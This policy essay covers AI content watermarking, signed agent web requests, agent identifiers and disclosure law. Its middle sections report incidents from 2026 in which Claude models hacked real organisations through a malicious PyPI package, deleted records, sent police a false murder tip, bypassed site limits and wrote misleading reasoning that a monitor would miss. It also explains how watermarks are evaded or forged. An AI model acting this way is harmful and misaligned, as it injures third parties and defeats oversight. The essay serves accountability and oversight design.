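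Perplexity wants Comet to work on every website without having to negotiate with the owners, so its argument for user choice also promotes its own product. If websites could insist on agreements, large companies such as Google and Meta would probably get them more easily than Perplexity would. Even so, Meta has not managed to get one from Amazon for Muse. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks how money will change hands if the big platforms do agree on rules for agents. Customers may start turning first to the company that controls the agent, with shops competing to supply that company.

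Meta's position also depends on whether it is running the website or the agent. When it was called Facebook, it sued Power Ventures for accessing its website after being told to stop, and now its own agent is unwelcome elsewhere.

News publishers want to count and control AI visits partly so they can charge AI companies for articles. Cloudflare sells bot protection and runs a service that lets websites charge crawlers, so it benefits when website owners worry about undeclared bots. Mozilla, which joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity, makes the Firefox browser and would lose if websites could decide which browsers their visitors may use. Shoppers and small websites would also be affected by whichever rule is adopted, but they have no comparable product to defend.

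## What can outsiders oversee once they recognize AI activity?

A website that recognizes an AI agent can block it, and much of the argument over disclosure has been about this use. Outsiders can also use recognition to trace a harmful action to the company responsible, report a fault, measure how much AI activity there is, or check what a provider says about its own systems. Anthropic's incidents of 2026 are a good test of these other uses, because at least one affected organization, a police department, learned what Claude had done only when Anthropic told it.

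### Who can do what

| Use | Who can do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Website operators, platforms, editors | A signal that software can check before anyone acts on the content or request |
| Tracing an action to a provider | Anyone who has the text, file or server log | A mark or signature that points to one provider |
| Reporting a fault | Whoever the fault affected | A contact address, and a time or identifier that the provider can look up |
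| Measuring AI activity | Researchers, platforms, companies such as Cloudflare | Many texts or requests, and known error rates |
| Checking a provider's account | Regulators, journalists, independent evaluators | Records that the provider does not control, or access to the provider's own |

Outsiders can usually trace AI output only as far as the provider. A fact-checker who learns that Claude wrote a memo still can't find out who asked for it. The police can sometimes go further by asking a court to order the provider to hand over account records.

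Measurement tolerates errors better than the other uses, because a researcher can correct a total without knowing which individual results were wrong. Suppose OpenAI's text detector flags 5% of a large collection of Spanish product reviews, and 5% of a similar collection in Romanian. With the detection rates from OpenAI's own test (69.0% in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian) and its 1% false positive rate, the true share *p* of marked reviews in Spanish satisfies

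0.05 = 0.690*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 5.9%. The same calculation for Romanian gives 9.7%. A researcher who compared only the flags would miss that marked text was much more common in Romanian. Even the corrected figures cover only ChatGPT's marked text, so they are minimums for AI text in general.

### What Anthropic's models did

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It added a fourth in a fuller assessment published in September. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected.

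In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to open an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It then uploaded three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

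The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a separate case in its own tests, for which it had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less severe behavior on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms it should not have, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. In one case, which Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes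 from the report, Mythos 5 needed data that a state agency sold. It found that the agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, requested one, and searched the database without paying.

Anthropic found most of this by searching transcripts of what its models wrote and did. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four intrusions. Outsiders had no comparable way to search because they didn't know what to look for in their own logs.

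### What the Philadelphia police could have known

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to contact it. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

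The tip ended up in the spam folder and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Seventy-two of the 81 days between the tip and the warning to the police passed before Anthropic found the tip, so a duty to report incidents immediately would have saved at most nine days. The White House announced such a duty on 9 October (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Its AI task force called reporting "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

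How much sooner the police could have learned the truth depends on what came with the tip.

In this case, the tip seems to have carried no identification as AI output. The police had the text, the time and perhaps an IP address. Claude had left the name and contact fields empty, so an officer would have seen an anonymous witness asking for a call without giving a number. That is odd, but people make such mistakes too. The police could have tried an AI detector, though the tip was only about 33 words long. In practice they learned nothing until 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the submission in the website's records, so the evidence had been there all along.

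**A watermark in the text** would be hard to detect in a tip this short. The tip's 33 words are about 44 tokens, less than a quarter of the length above which the EU's Code requires a watermark. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, marked text scored an average of 1.4 per token. Unmarked text of 44 tokens would score that high by chance about 8 times in 1,000. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would therefore catch a tip like this about half the time, and one with a 0.1% rate would usually miss it. Stock phrases such as "please contact me" probably carry even less signal than the example assumes.

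If the website had automatically tested every tip, the police could have had a result that night. That would have required access to Anthropic's detector. A positive result would not have justified discarding the tip, since it could have been a false alarm or a real witness's statement that Claude had translated. A sensible officer would have asked Anthropic about the tip, and Anthropic could have searched its transcripts for the sentence.

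If the request had carried a signature and a contact address, the website, or a company that protects it, could have checked the signature before accepting the form. It would have learned that software using Anthropic's key was trying to submit a tip. It could then have refused the form or accepted it with a label. Refusing such forms might block real information that a person used an agent to send.

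If the site had accepted the tip, an officer could have sent the time and the web page to the contact address on Monday 20 July, 70 days before Anthropic found the tip on its own. Anthropic could then have looked up the test and confirmed that the tip had not come from a witness, which the signature alone could not show. The signature would have proved what the tip contained only if it covered the contents of the form.

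This is the best of the three outcomes, but it depends on somebody checking. If the website had ignored signatures and nobody had read the spam folder, the police would still have learned nothing before October.

### Would signatures have helped in the other cases?

Signatures might have helped the US State Department. According to Curi and colleagues, Anthropic told the department in October that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. One strange application is easy to overlook, but if staff had noticed the signature on the first, they could have searched for that signature and found the others as they arrived.

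Signatures would probably have helped less with the intrusions. Signing software has to sit between the model and the internet, and the prompts in these tests stated that there was no internet connection. Whoever set up the tests had little reason to install such software for traffic they did not expect. An identification system built only into a provider's released products would also have missed these cases, because they occurred in testing.

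A signature can also get lost when an agent works through somebody else's computer. The malicious PyPI package ran on other people's machines, so any requests it sent would have looked like the owners' traffic. Claude also exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. If one of those commands had contacted another website, the request would have appeared to come from the university.

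But identification that the provider's servers add has the important advantage of not depending on the model's cooperation. Claude wrote the false tip as if it were a human witness. Telling the model to introduce itself as an AI might have prevented this, but would have relied on the same judgment that went wrong. Signing software would have added the signature whatever the model wrote.

The PyPI incident shows why this independence matters. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested a new monitoring system that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed this incident because the reasoning was misleading. Signing software doesn't interpret anything, so it doesn't have this weakness.

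Signing requests can also help outsiders recognize AI activity despite some workarounds. When Claude used a shortened link to get past the length limit in its web-reading tool, the tool presumably still made the request. If the tool signed every request, including those that followed a redirect, the destination would have received a signature.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent many such accidents, which is better than making them easier to trace. It does not help with agents that customers use on the live web.

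### Identifiers for individual agents

Anthropic has Claude complete each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times. The police could not have used a signature in Anthropic's name to tell which of those runs had contacted them. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, has worked with various co-authors on identifiers that could single out a particular run.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude. People who deal with that instance could look up information linked to its identifier. The proposal is partly meant to help investigators find out whom to investigate after an incident. They consider identifiers most justified where a system could have a large impact, for example when it makes payments or contacts people. The Philadelphia tip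 would be an example of contacting people.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains how an identifier could connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. Not everyone would have to see all of this. When an agent makes a payment, the identifier could be visible to one or more of the bank, the recipient and the company that runs the bank's API. A shop might see only that an agent was paying, while the bank could see whose agent it was. The paper calls this additional information an "agent card".

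*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the information could include certifications and a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. It compares agent identifiers to the process IDs that let an operating system monitor or restrict one program without affecting the rest. If the police had given Anthropic an identifier, Anthropic could have stopped only the run that sent the false tip.

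Websites already have some partial substitutes. When a user gives an app access to an online account, the service often issues an OAuth token, a digital pass that works only for that app and account. The service can use the token to trace what the app did. But tokens help only where the agent logs in, and the police form required no login. IP addresses may not distinguish one instance from another. Identifiers have a weakness too, since somebody could steal one and act in another agent's name.

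An agent's record could also include its history and reports of earlier incidents. If the State Department had reported the visa application in May, a website that encountered the same test model in July could have treated it more cautiously. It is less clear who should keep such a record. A provider has a reason to leave out embarrassing incidents, and a competitor could file false reports if anyone could add them. An independent body could check each report, but it would need the provider's logs.

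Some parts of these proposals are now in use or in development. Web Bot Auth connects a request to a web address, and the draft "Signature Agent card" would let an operator describe its agent. AWS plans to give each customer a separate key. With these, a website could identify which company to contact, but not which of the company's thousands of agents made a mistake.

A permanent identifier for each agent would raise the same tracking problem as a separate key for each user. If an agent gets a new identifier for each session, a website can't recognize an agent that misbehaved in an earlier session, though the provider still can. Session identifiers seem good enough for reporting faults, because the provider is responsible for fixing them.

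### Checking a provider's account

Much of what the public knows about the intrusions comes from Anthropic's own transcripts, and Anthropic has already had to revise its account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that belief, and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

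A signature can show that a model sent a request, but not why, so it could not have settled that question. To find out why, an outsider needs the transcripts. Anthropic published the transcript from the PyPI incident. Under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks, it also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to other transcripts and permission to interview staff.

Outsiders' own records are better suited to checking what a model did, to whom and when. The UK institute ran its own tests, so it could publish a report on 4 August without waiting for Anthropic to investigate. The Philadelphia police could confirm from their records that the tip existed and had gone to spam, but only after Anthropic told them about it.

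Other readers of Anthropic's October report could check little of it because Anthropic did not name the organizations involved. It withheld the names partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names the public cannot tell whether the list is complete.

If Anthropic's agents signed their requests, any organization could search its logs for the signature and compare the results with Anthropic's report. Finding a signed request that the report should have mentioned would be strong evidence of an omission, unless somebody had stolen the signing key or replayed an old request. Finding no such request would not confirm that the report was complete, because the agents might have sent some requests unsigned.

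### Attackers who avoid identification

All of this assumes that the provider wants outsiders to recognize its systems, or at least has to let them. An attacker can avoid identification by using an open-weight model or buying access to a provider's model through an unauthorized reseller.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer controls the software that chooses the words and sends the requests, so they can leave out both the watermark and the signature. With resold access, the model still runs on the provider's servers, which can watermark its text. But the attacker's own software contacts the victim, so the provider cannot sign those requests.

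| How someone runs the AI | Can the provider watermark the text? | Can the provider sign the requests? | Where does tracing lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on the provider's servers | Yes | Yes | To the provider, which can look up the customer |
| A customer's own agent that uses the provider's model | Yes | No, but the customer can | To the provider or the customer |
| Resold access to the provider's model | Yes | No | To the provider and then the reseller's account |
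| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | Only if the user leaves the watermark in | No | Often nowhere |

A watermark could still help against resold access. If a company received a long fraudulent email with a provider's watermark, it could send the email to the provider, which might find and close the account that generated it. The attacker could then buy access from another reseller or switch to an open model, so closing the account would mainly make attacks more expensive and less convenient.

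Because attackers can avoid identification, a hospital that faces thousands of unsigned login attempts should block them without first trying to find out which AI model, if any, made them. Identification helps much more in cases like the Philadelphia tip, where the provider did not want to hide and would have benefited from an early complaint.

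## Which recognition duties should developers bear?

An attacker who runs an open-weight model will ignore any recognition duty, so a duty is worth imposing only if its effect on companies and users who are likely to comply justifies the burden. Detection tools, signed requests and disclosure laws help outsiders recognize AI activity, but they have different weaknesses.

| | Text watermark detector | Signed requests | Disclosure law for agents (H.R. 9915, as proposed) |
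|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check? | The provider and anyone it admits | Any website | Anyone can read the declared name, but not confirm it |
| How can the signal disappear? | Paraphrasing often removes it | The sender leaves it out | The sender breaks the law |
| Does checking help forgers? | A yes/no verdict helps a little, detailed scores a lot | No | Forgers don't need to check, because anyone can copy a name |
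| What can false attribution cost? | A writer's reputation, or a student's place | A company's access to a website | A fine of up to $53,000 per violation |
| What does it reveal about users? | Nothing in the mark itself, if the provider uses one key for everyone | Only the company, if all users share its key | The agent's purpose, and so perhaps the user's |

### Secret keys and public keys

Anyone with the secret key to a text watermark can both test for the mark and forge it. If the provider keeps the key on its own server, an adversary can still learn something from each answer the server gives, because every answer depends on the key.

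Websites check a signature with a public key, which does not let anyone create one. Having a website check many signatures doesn't help an adversary forge one, because the adversary can already compute every result with the public key.

In the Web Bot Auth draft, Meunier and Major forbid signatures based on a secret that the sender and the website share. With a shared secret, a booking site could check ChatGPT Agent's requests but could also fabricate them, so OpenAI could plausibly deny having sent the real ones. Text watermarks still have this problem because, as Milis and colleagues explain, nobody has yet built a public-key version that is both practical and robust.

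Signatures are easier to evade than watermarks because a sender can just leave a signature out, whereas removing a watermark takes some rewriting.

The risk of creating a verification oracle is therefore a strong reason to keep word-by-word text scores from the public, and a fairly strong reason to limit querying of image detectors that use neural networks. It is a weak reason to withhold yes/no verdicts on text, and no reason to restrict a metadata checker or a list of public keys.

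A disclosure law can punish a company for leaving out a signal, but it doesn't help a booking site check whether the name an AI system declares is genuine. Laws and signatures would work better together, with the law requiring the signature and the site checking it.

### Marking content

Outsiders can use a provider's detection tool only if the provider has marked the content. Marking seems to have little downside for users, at least in prose. The EU, California, China and India already require some form of marking, though not all of them require it for text. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code must also test whether their marks survive ordinary handling, such as printing and scanning a picture or translating a text into another language and back.

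A serious objection to watermarks is that they don't distinguish a fabricated memo from a real one that Claude translated. Metadata can be more informative, and the Code encourages providers to record what the system did, such as removing an object. A text watermark has no room for this information. But without a watermark, readers would still guess from style, which doesn't distinguish the two memos either.

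The duty to mark outputs therefore seems justified for images, audio, video and longer texts. It makes less sense for very short answers and most computer code, where detectors often fail to find the mark.

### A public yes/no verdict

A public verdict would help people who are unlikely to qualify as experts, such as accused students. Milis and colleagues add that personal agents increasingly write to people on their users' behalf, and a public detector would let recipients check those messages. California and the Code already require public tools for images, video and audio that the public may see, so the main question is whether to require them for text too.

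The best objection is that teachers and editors will treat a fallible result as proof. A stricter cut-off for the public tool would help. OpenAI's detector catches 92% of unaltered 400-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, the trade-off would be roughly as follows:

| False positive rate | Marked texts detected | False accusations in 20,000 unmarked essays |
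|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 2 |

A public tool with the strictest of these cut-offs would miss half of the marked texts, but its positive results would be much more reliable. Experts could keep the 1% cut-off.

Two cut-offs would also make the public tool less useful to adversaries. If someone edited a text only until the public tool stopped detecting the mark, the experts' tool could still detect it. A forger who submitted versions of a human-written text until one tested positive would need about 10,000 attempts on average instead of 100. A careful adversary could keep editing past the public cut-off, but would damage the text more.

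Providers should probably be required to let the public check whether their systems wrote a longer text, provided the check uses a strict cut-off and limits queries. They should publish its error rates first, so that people know how little a negative result proves.

### Fuller results for experts

Experts could learn more from a detector's score than from its verdict. The Code requires providers to give experts access to their detectors, but it doesn't require providers to show them scores. It allows tools to report what proportion of the content the system made and where the changes are.

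Detector scores are also what forgers need most, so providers would have to vet users, limit queries and close accounts that leak results. An independent body could do the vetting, so that providers don't choose who may investigate them. People accused because of a detector's result should be able to have an approved expert run a second test.

### Publishing error rates

Nobody can judge a positive result without knowing how often the detector is wrong. Publishing error rates would take the Code's signatories little extra work, since they already have to measure accuracy on content of varied length and subject. They must report the results, but the Code doesn't require public release.

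One objection is that the figures help adversaries. OpenAI's figures show that its detector catches only 17% of texts after someone changes a quarter of the words, so a cheating student can learn from them roughly how much to edit. But a student who rephrases the whole text can usually evade detection without the figures, while a teacher who relies on the detector has no other way to learn how fallible it is.

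A more practical problem is that each company could choose tests that make its results look good, such as tests on long English essays. A useful rule would specify the false positive rate, text lengths, languages and types of writing. This duty probably offers the most benefit of all the candidates relative to its burden, and it would make a public verdict much safer.

### Signing traffic from hosted agents

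Signing hosted agents' traffic is easy and doesn't depend on the AI model's judgment. But no law described here requires it, and the draft standard leaves the choice to the sender. H.R. 9915 would require a name and a purpose but not a signature.

The duty could be modest. Meunier and Major list common reasons for websites to identify bots, including limiting their requests, setting rules for them and grouping their visits in logs. For most of these purposes, a website needs only the web address where the bot's company publishes its keys, not the user's name.

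The best objection is that websites will block agents that identify themselves, as Amazon has threatened to do. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 5051, would address this by giving users a right to use agents. Users could appoint a registered agent to act for them on covered platforms on the same terms as the users themselves, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In return, the agent's provider would register with the FTC and accept duties on privacy, security and data use.

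That seems a fairer exchange than requiring agents to identify themselves while leaving websites free to turn them away. Registration could burden small developers, though, and a website may have good reasons to refuse a particular agent. A narrower rule could require large platforms to justify blocking a signed agent that behaves well.

### A contact for reports

A police department can tell from a signature whose agent submitted a form, but its staff also need somewhere to send questions. The Code requires signatories to follow up on substantiated complaints about their marks and detectors. It doesn't cover complaints about what an agent did on a website.

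A provider that accepts complaints would obviously have to handle many mistaken or invented reports. Signed requests would help here too, because a website could attach the signed request from its log and the provider could automatically confirm that the signature was its own before a person read the complaint. A contact address is cheap and reveals nothing about users, so every company that runs agents on the open web should have one, though it would achieve little without a deadline for replying.

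### Disclosing purpose

H.R. 9915 and New York's bill on news crawlers would both require bots to state their purpose, which matters most to publishers that object to AI training. New York's legislature has passed its bill, but it is too early to call it law. Critics still described it as a proposal in late October, although Bloomberg Government ran the headline *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*.

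Those critics include Bailey and Vartanian (2026), who argue in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* that a declared purpose is a poor guide to harm, since a company could identify itself, request pages 10,000 times a minute and still comply with the New York bill. They also defend journalists' need to investigate websites anonymously, as does the lawyer Evan Brown in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (2026).

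When an AI company's system requests an article, the website can't verify the stated purpose of the request. A signed statement of purpose would still be useful later, because a company that had signed "not for training" could not easily deny having said so if the article turned up in its training data.

A duty to disclose the purpose of crawling makes most sense for companies that crawl in bulk and know their purpose. They could choose from a few broad categories, such as training and search, which OpenAI already distinguishes by giving its crawlers different names. Personal agents should be exempt because their users may not have settled on a purpose or may want to keep it private.

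### Providers, deployers and users

Each duty should fall on whoever can carry it out. The provider controls the watermark key and how its agent identifies itself. A deployer, such as a newspaper that uses AI to write summaries, knows what it publishes and can label it. A user knows whether a university or magazine allows AI, but usually can't change the headers an agent sends.

H.R. 9915 could make a shopper liable for how their agent identifies itself. It would be better to hold the developer responsible for how the agent identifies itself by default, and the user only for deliberately disguising the agent.

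Many AI products involve two providers. If a start-up builds a letter-writing app on another company's model, the start-up is the provider of the app under the EU's AI Act. The Code lets it rely on the model developer's watermark, detector and test results, but the start-up remains responsible if the marks don't work. This is hard on companies that can't test their own output, such as OpenAI customers who turn on watermarking but have no access to the detector. The Code only encourages model developers to provide detectors to such customers. It should probably require this of any developer that sells access to a watermarked model.

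The same start-up might offer an agent that browses the web from the start-up's own servers. The model developer can't sign the agent's requests because it doesn't send them, so the start-up should sign them and answer complaints.

**In-browser agents** are a harder case because their signing keys would be easy to steal. For now, their providers could add a truthful product name to requests, and later sign requests from their own servers. To protect people who use an agent only to read, lawmakers could limit the duty to actions that affect others, such as making a payment, submitting a form or posting a comment. Websites would then still have difficulty distinguishing agents that only read pages from people.

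**Resold access** separates the provider from the person using the model. The provider should watermark the text regardless of who bought access, and an authorized reseller that offers its own agent should sign the agent's requests. The provider may not know that an unauthorized reseller exists. A sensible approach here is to follow California's rule for licensed systems that stop adding disclosures, which doesn't require the provider to search for violations but does require it to act quickly once it learns of one.

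### Open-weight models

Watermarks and signatures both depend on keeping a key from anyone who might misuse it. A developer that releases a model with a built-in watermark must also release the watermark key, because the software needs it to choose words. Anyone who downloads the model can then switch the watermark off, or forge it by using the key to compute word-by-word scores. Signing keys have the same problem, and the Code excuses signatories from keeping the key for signed metadata secret when a system runs locally and cannot protect it.

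It is therefore reasonable to ask less of a developer of an open-weight model. It could turn marking on by default and explain how to keep it working. It could also publish a detector, which would add no oracle risk because adversaries already have the key. The detector would detect output from people who kept the default settings, but a positive result would be weak evidence in a dispute because the mark would be easy to forge.

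A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it should have the same duties as a company that runs a closed model, because it can choose a new secret key and keep it on those servers. This matters because many people use open-weight models through such services instead of downloading them.

Lawmakers could go further and forbid the release of models whose marks can be removed. That would ban almost every open-weight text model to protect a signal that people can often remove by paraphrasing. There may be other reasons to restrict open-weight models, but recognition alone seems a poor one.

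### Will only honest companies comply?

EFF argues that identification rules burden legitimate users without stopping abusive bots. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, EFF staff members Daly and Noble (2026) oppose the Senate version of the federal bill, which Senators Wicker and Luján introduced in November. EFF cites Facebook, which shut down the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation on the platform. Bailey and Vartanian add that identifying a crawler doesn't reduce the number of requests it sends or provide payment to the publisher for its articles. Vartanian or Bailey works at the Internet Archive, which depends on crawling, so the argument also serves the Archive's interests.

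News publishers draw the opposite conclusion. In MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, Danielle Coffey, head of the trade group News/Media Alliance, says the law has to impose penalties because existing technical tools can't protect publishers from operators that disguise themselves.

This reply works for companies that a regulator can find. A large AI developer has offices, customers and a reputation, so a fine could change how its crawler behaves. An anonymous operator that sends requests through thousands of home connections has much less to fear, so publishers would still need to rate-limit and block its requests.

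The objection also doesn't account for mistakes by honest companies, such as the false tip in Philadelphia. It is therefore a strong argument against the claim that recognition duties will stop attackers, but a weak one against duties meant to make accidents easier to trace.

### Does unmarked content seem more genuine?

Senator Becker, who wrote California's law, worried that visible labels would lead people to trust unlabeled content. Experiments support this concern. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, studied 877 German Instagram users who looked at 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images and then judged whether the events shown had really happened.

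The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by about 0.05. The increase is small, but a social media feed may contain many unlabeled images for each labeled one. Greater trust in an unlabeled photograph is an improvement if the photograph is real.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found a similar effect in two experiments with 11,044 participants. Labels also made people less likely to believe and share posts whose claims were true. Participants seem to have confused whether an AI made the picture with whether the accompanying claim was accurate.

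The German research center CISPA also reports from its own survey that people more often believed false posts that carried no label. Most participants in its user study still supported labels but worried about missing and incorrect ones. The study's paper, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), describes earlier research in which labels reduced trust in true headlines because readers assumed an AI had written the whole text.

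These experiments tested labels that people saw without asking for them. A detection tool affects only those who use it, and it can display a warning that content with no detected mark may still be AI-generated. It is unclear whether such a warning works. The Code suggests that providers test how well people understand their detectors' results, and requiring those tests would be a reasonable response to the objection. The problem may become more serious in California in 2027, when large platforms start displaying information about AI content to everyone.

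### Compelled disclosure and free speech

In the United States, a law that forces a company to publish information regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a challenge often turns on which test the court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual starting point for laws that tell speakers what to say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
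- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. The law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most laws pass.

Courts disagree about how far disclosure duties can go. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI might still win. The appeal was still pending in late July (Swift, 2026, *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*).

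The free speech group FIRE objects to compulsory AI labels more generally. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that they force people to carry the government's message, and cites *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a court struck down a California law on election deepfakes. That law let satirists publish manipulated content only with a disclaimer. According to the think tank AEI, the court said this requirement "would kill the joke", and the disclaimer could have filled a phone's whole screen.

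Rules about bots also raise a concern about anonymity. Lamo and Calo (2019) warned that the government might have to unmask the person behind an account to prove that the account was an undisclosed bot. Bailey and Vartanian cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people identify themselves before receiving certain political publications. They argue that people who use crawlers to read public web pages deserve the same protection.

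On the other side, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues in the xAI case that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. Supporters of the California law compare the summaries it requires to an ingredient label. Even EFF, which opposed an early version of California's bot law, conceded that some targeted labeling rules could be constitutional.

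The duties to publish error rates and a contact address look easiest to defend, because they concern facts about the provider's own product. A signature that names only the agent's company avoids much of the concern about anonymity, since it doesn't reveal who is reading. The case for requiring hidden marks is less certain, because they are embedded in text that users may present as their own speech, but they leave the visible message unchanged. Requiring a visible disclaimer on someone's political satire, or requiring a reporter to state why she is visiting a website, would be much harder to defend.
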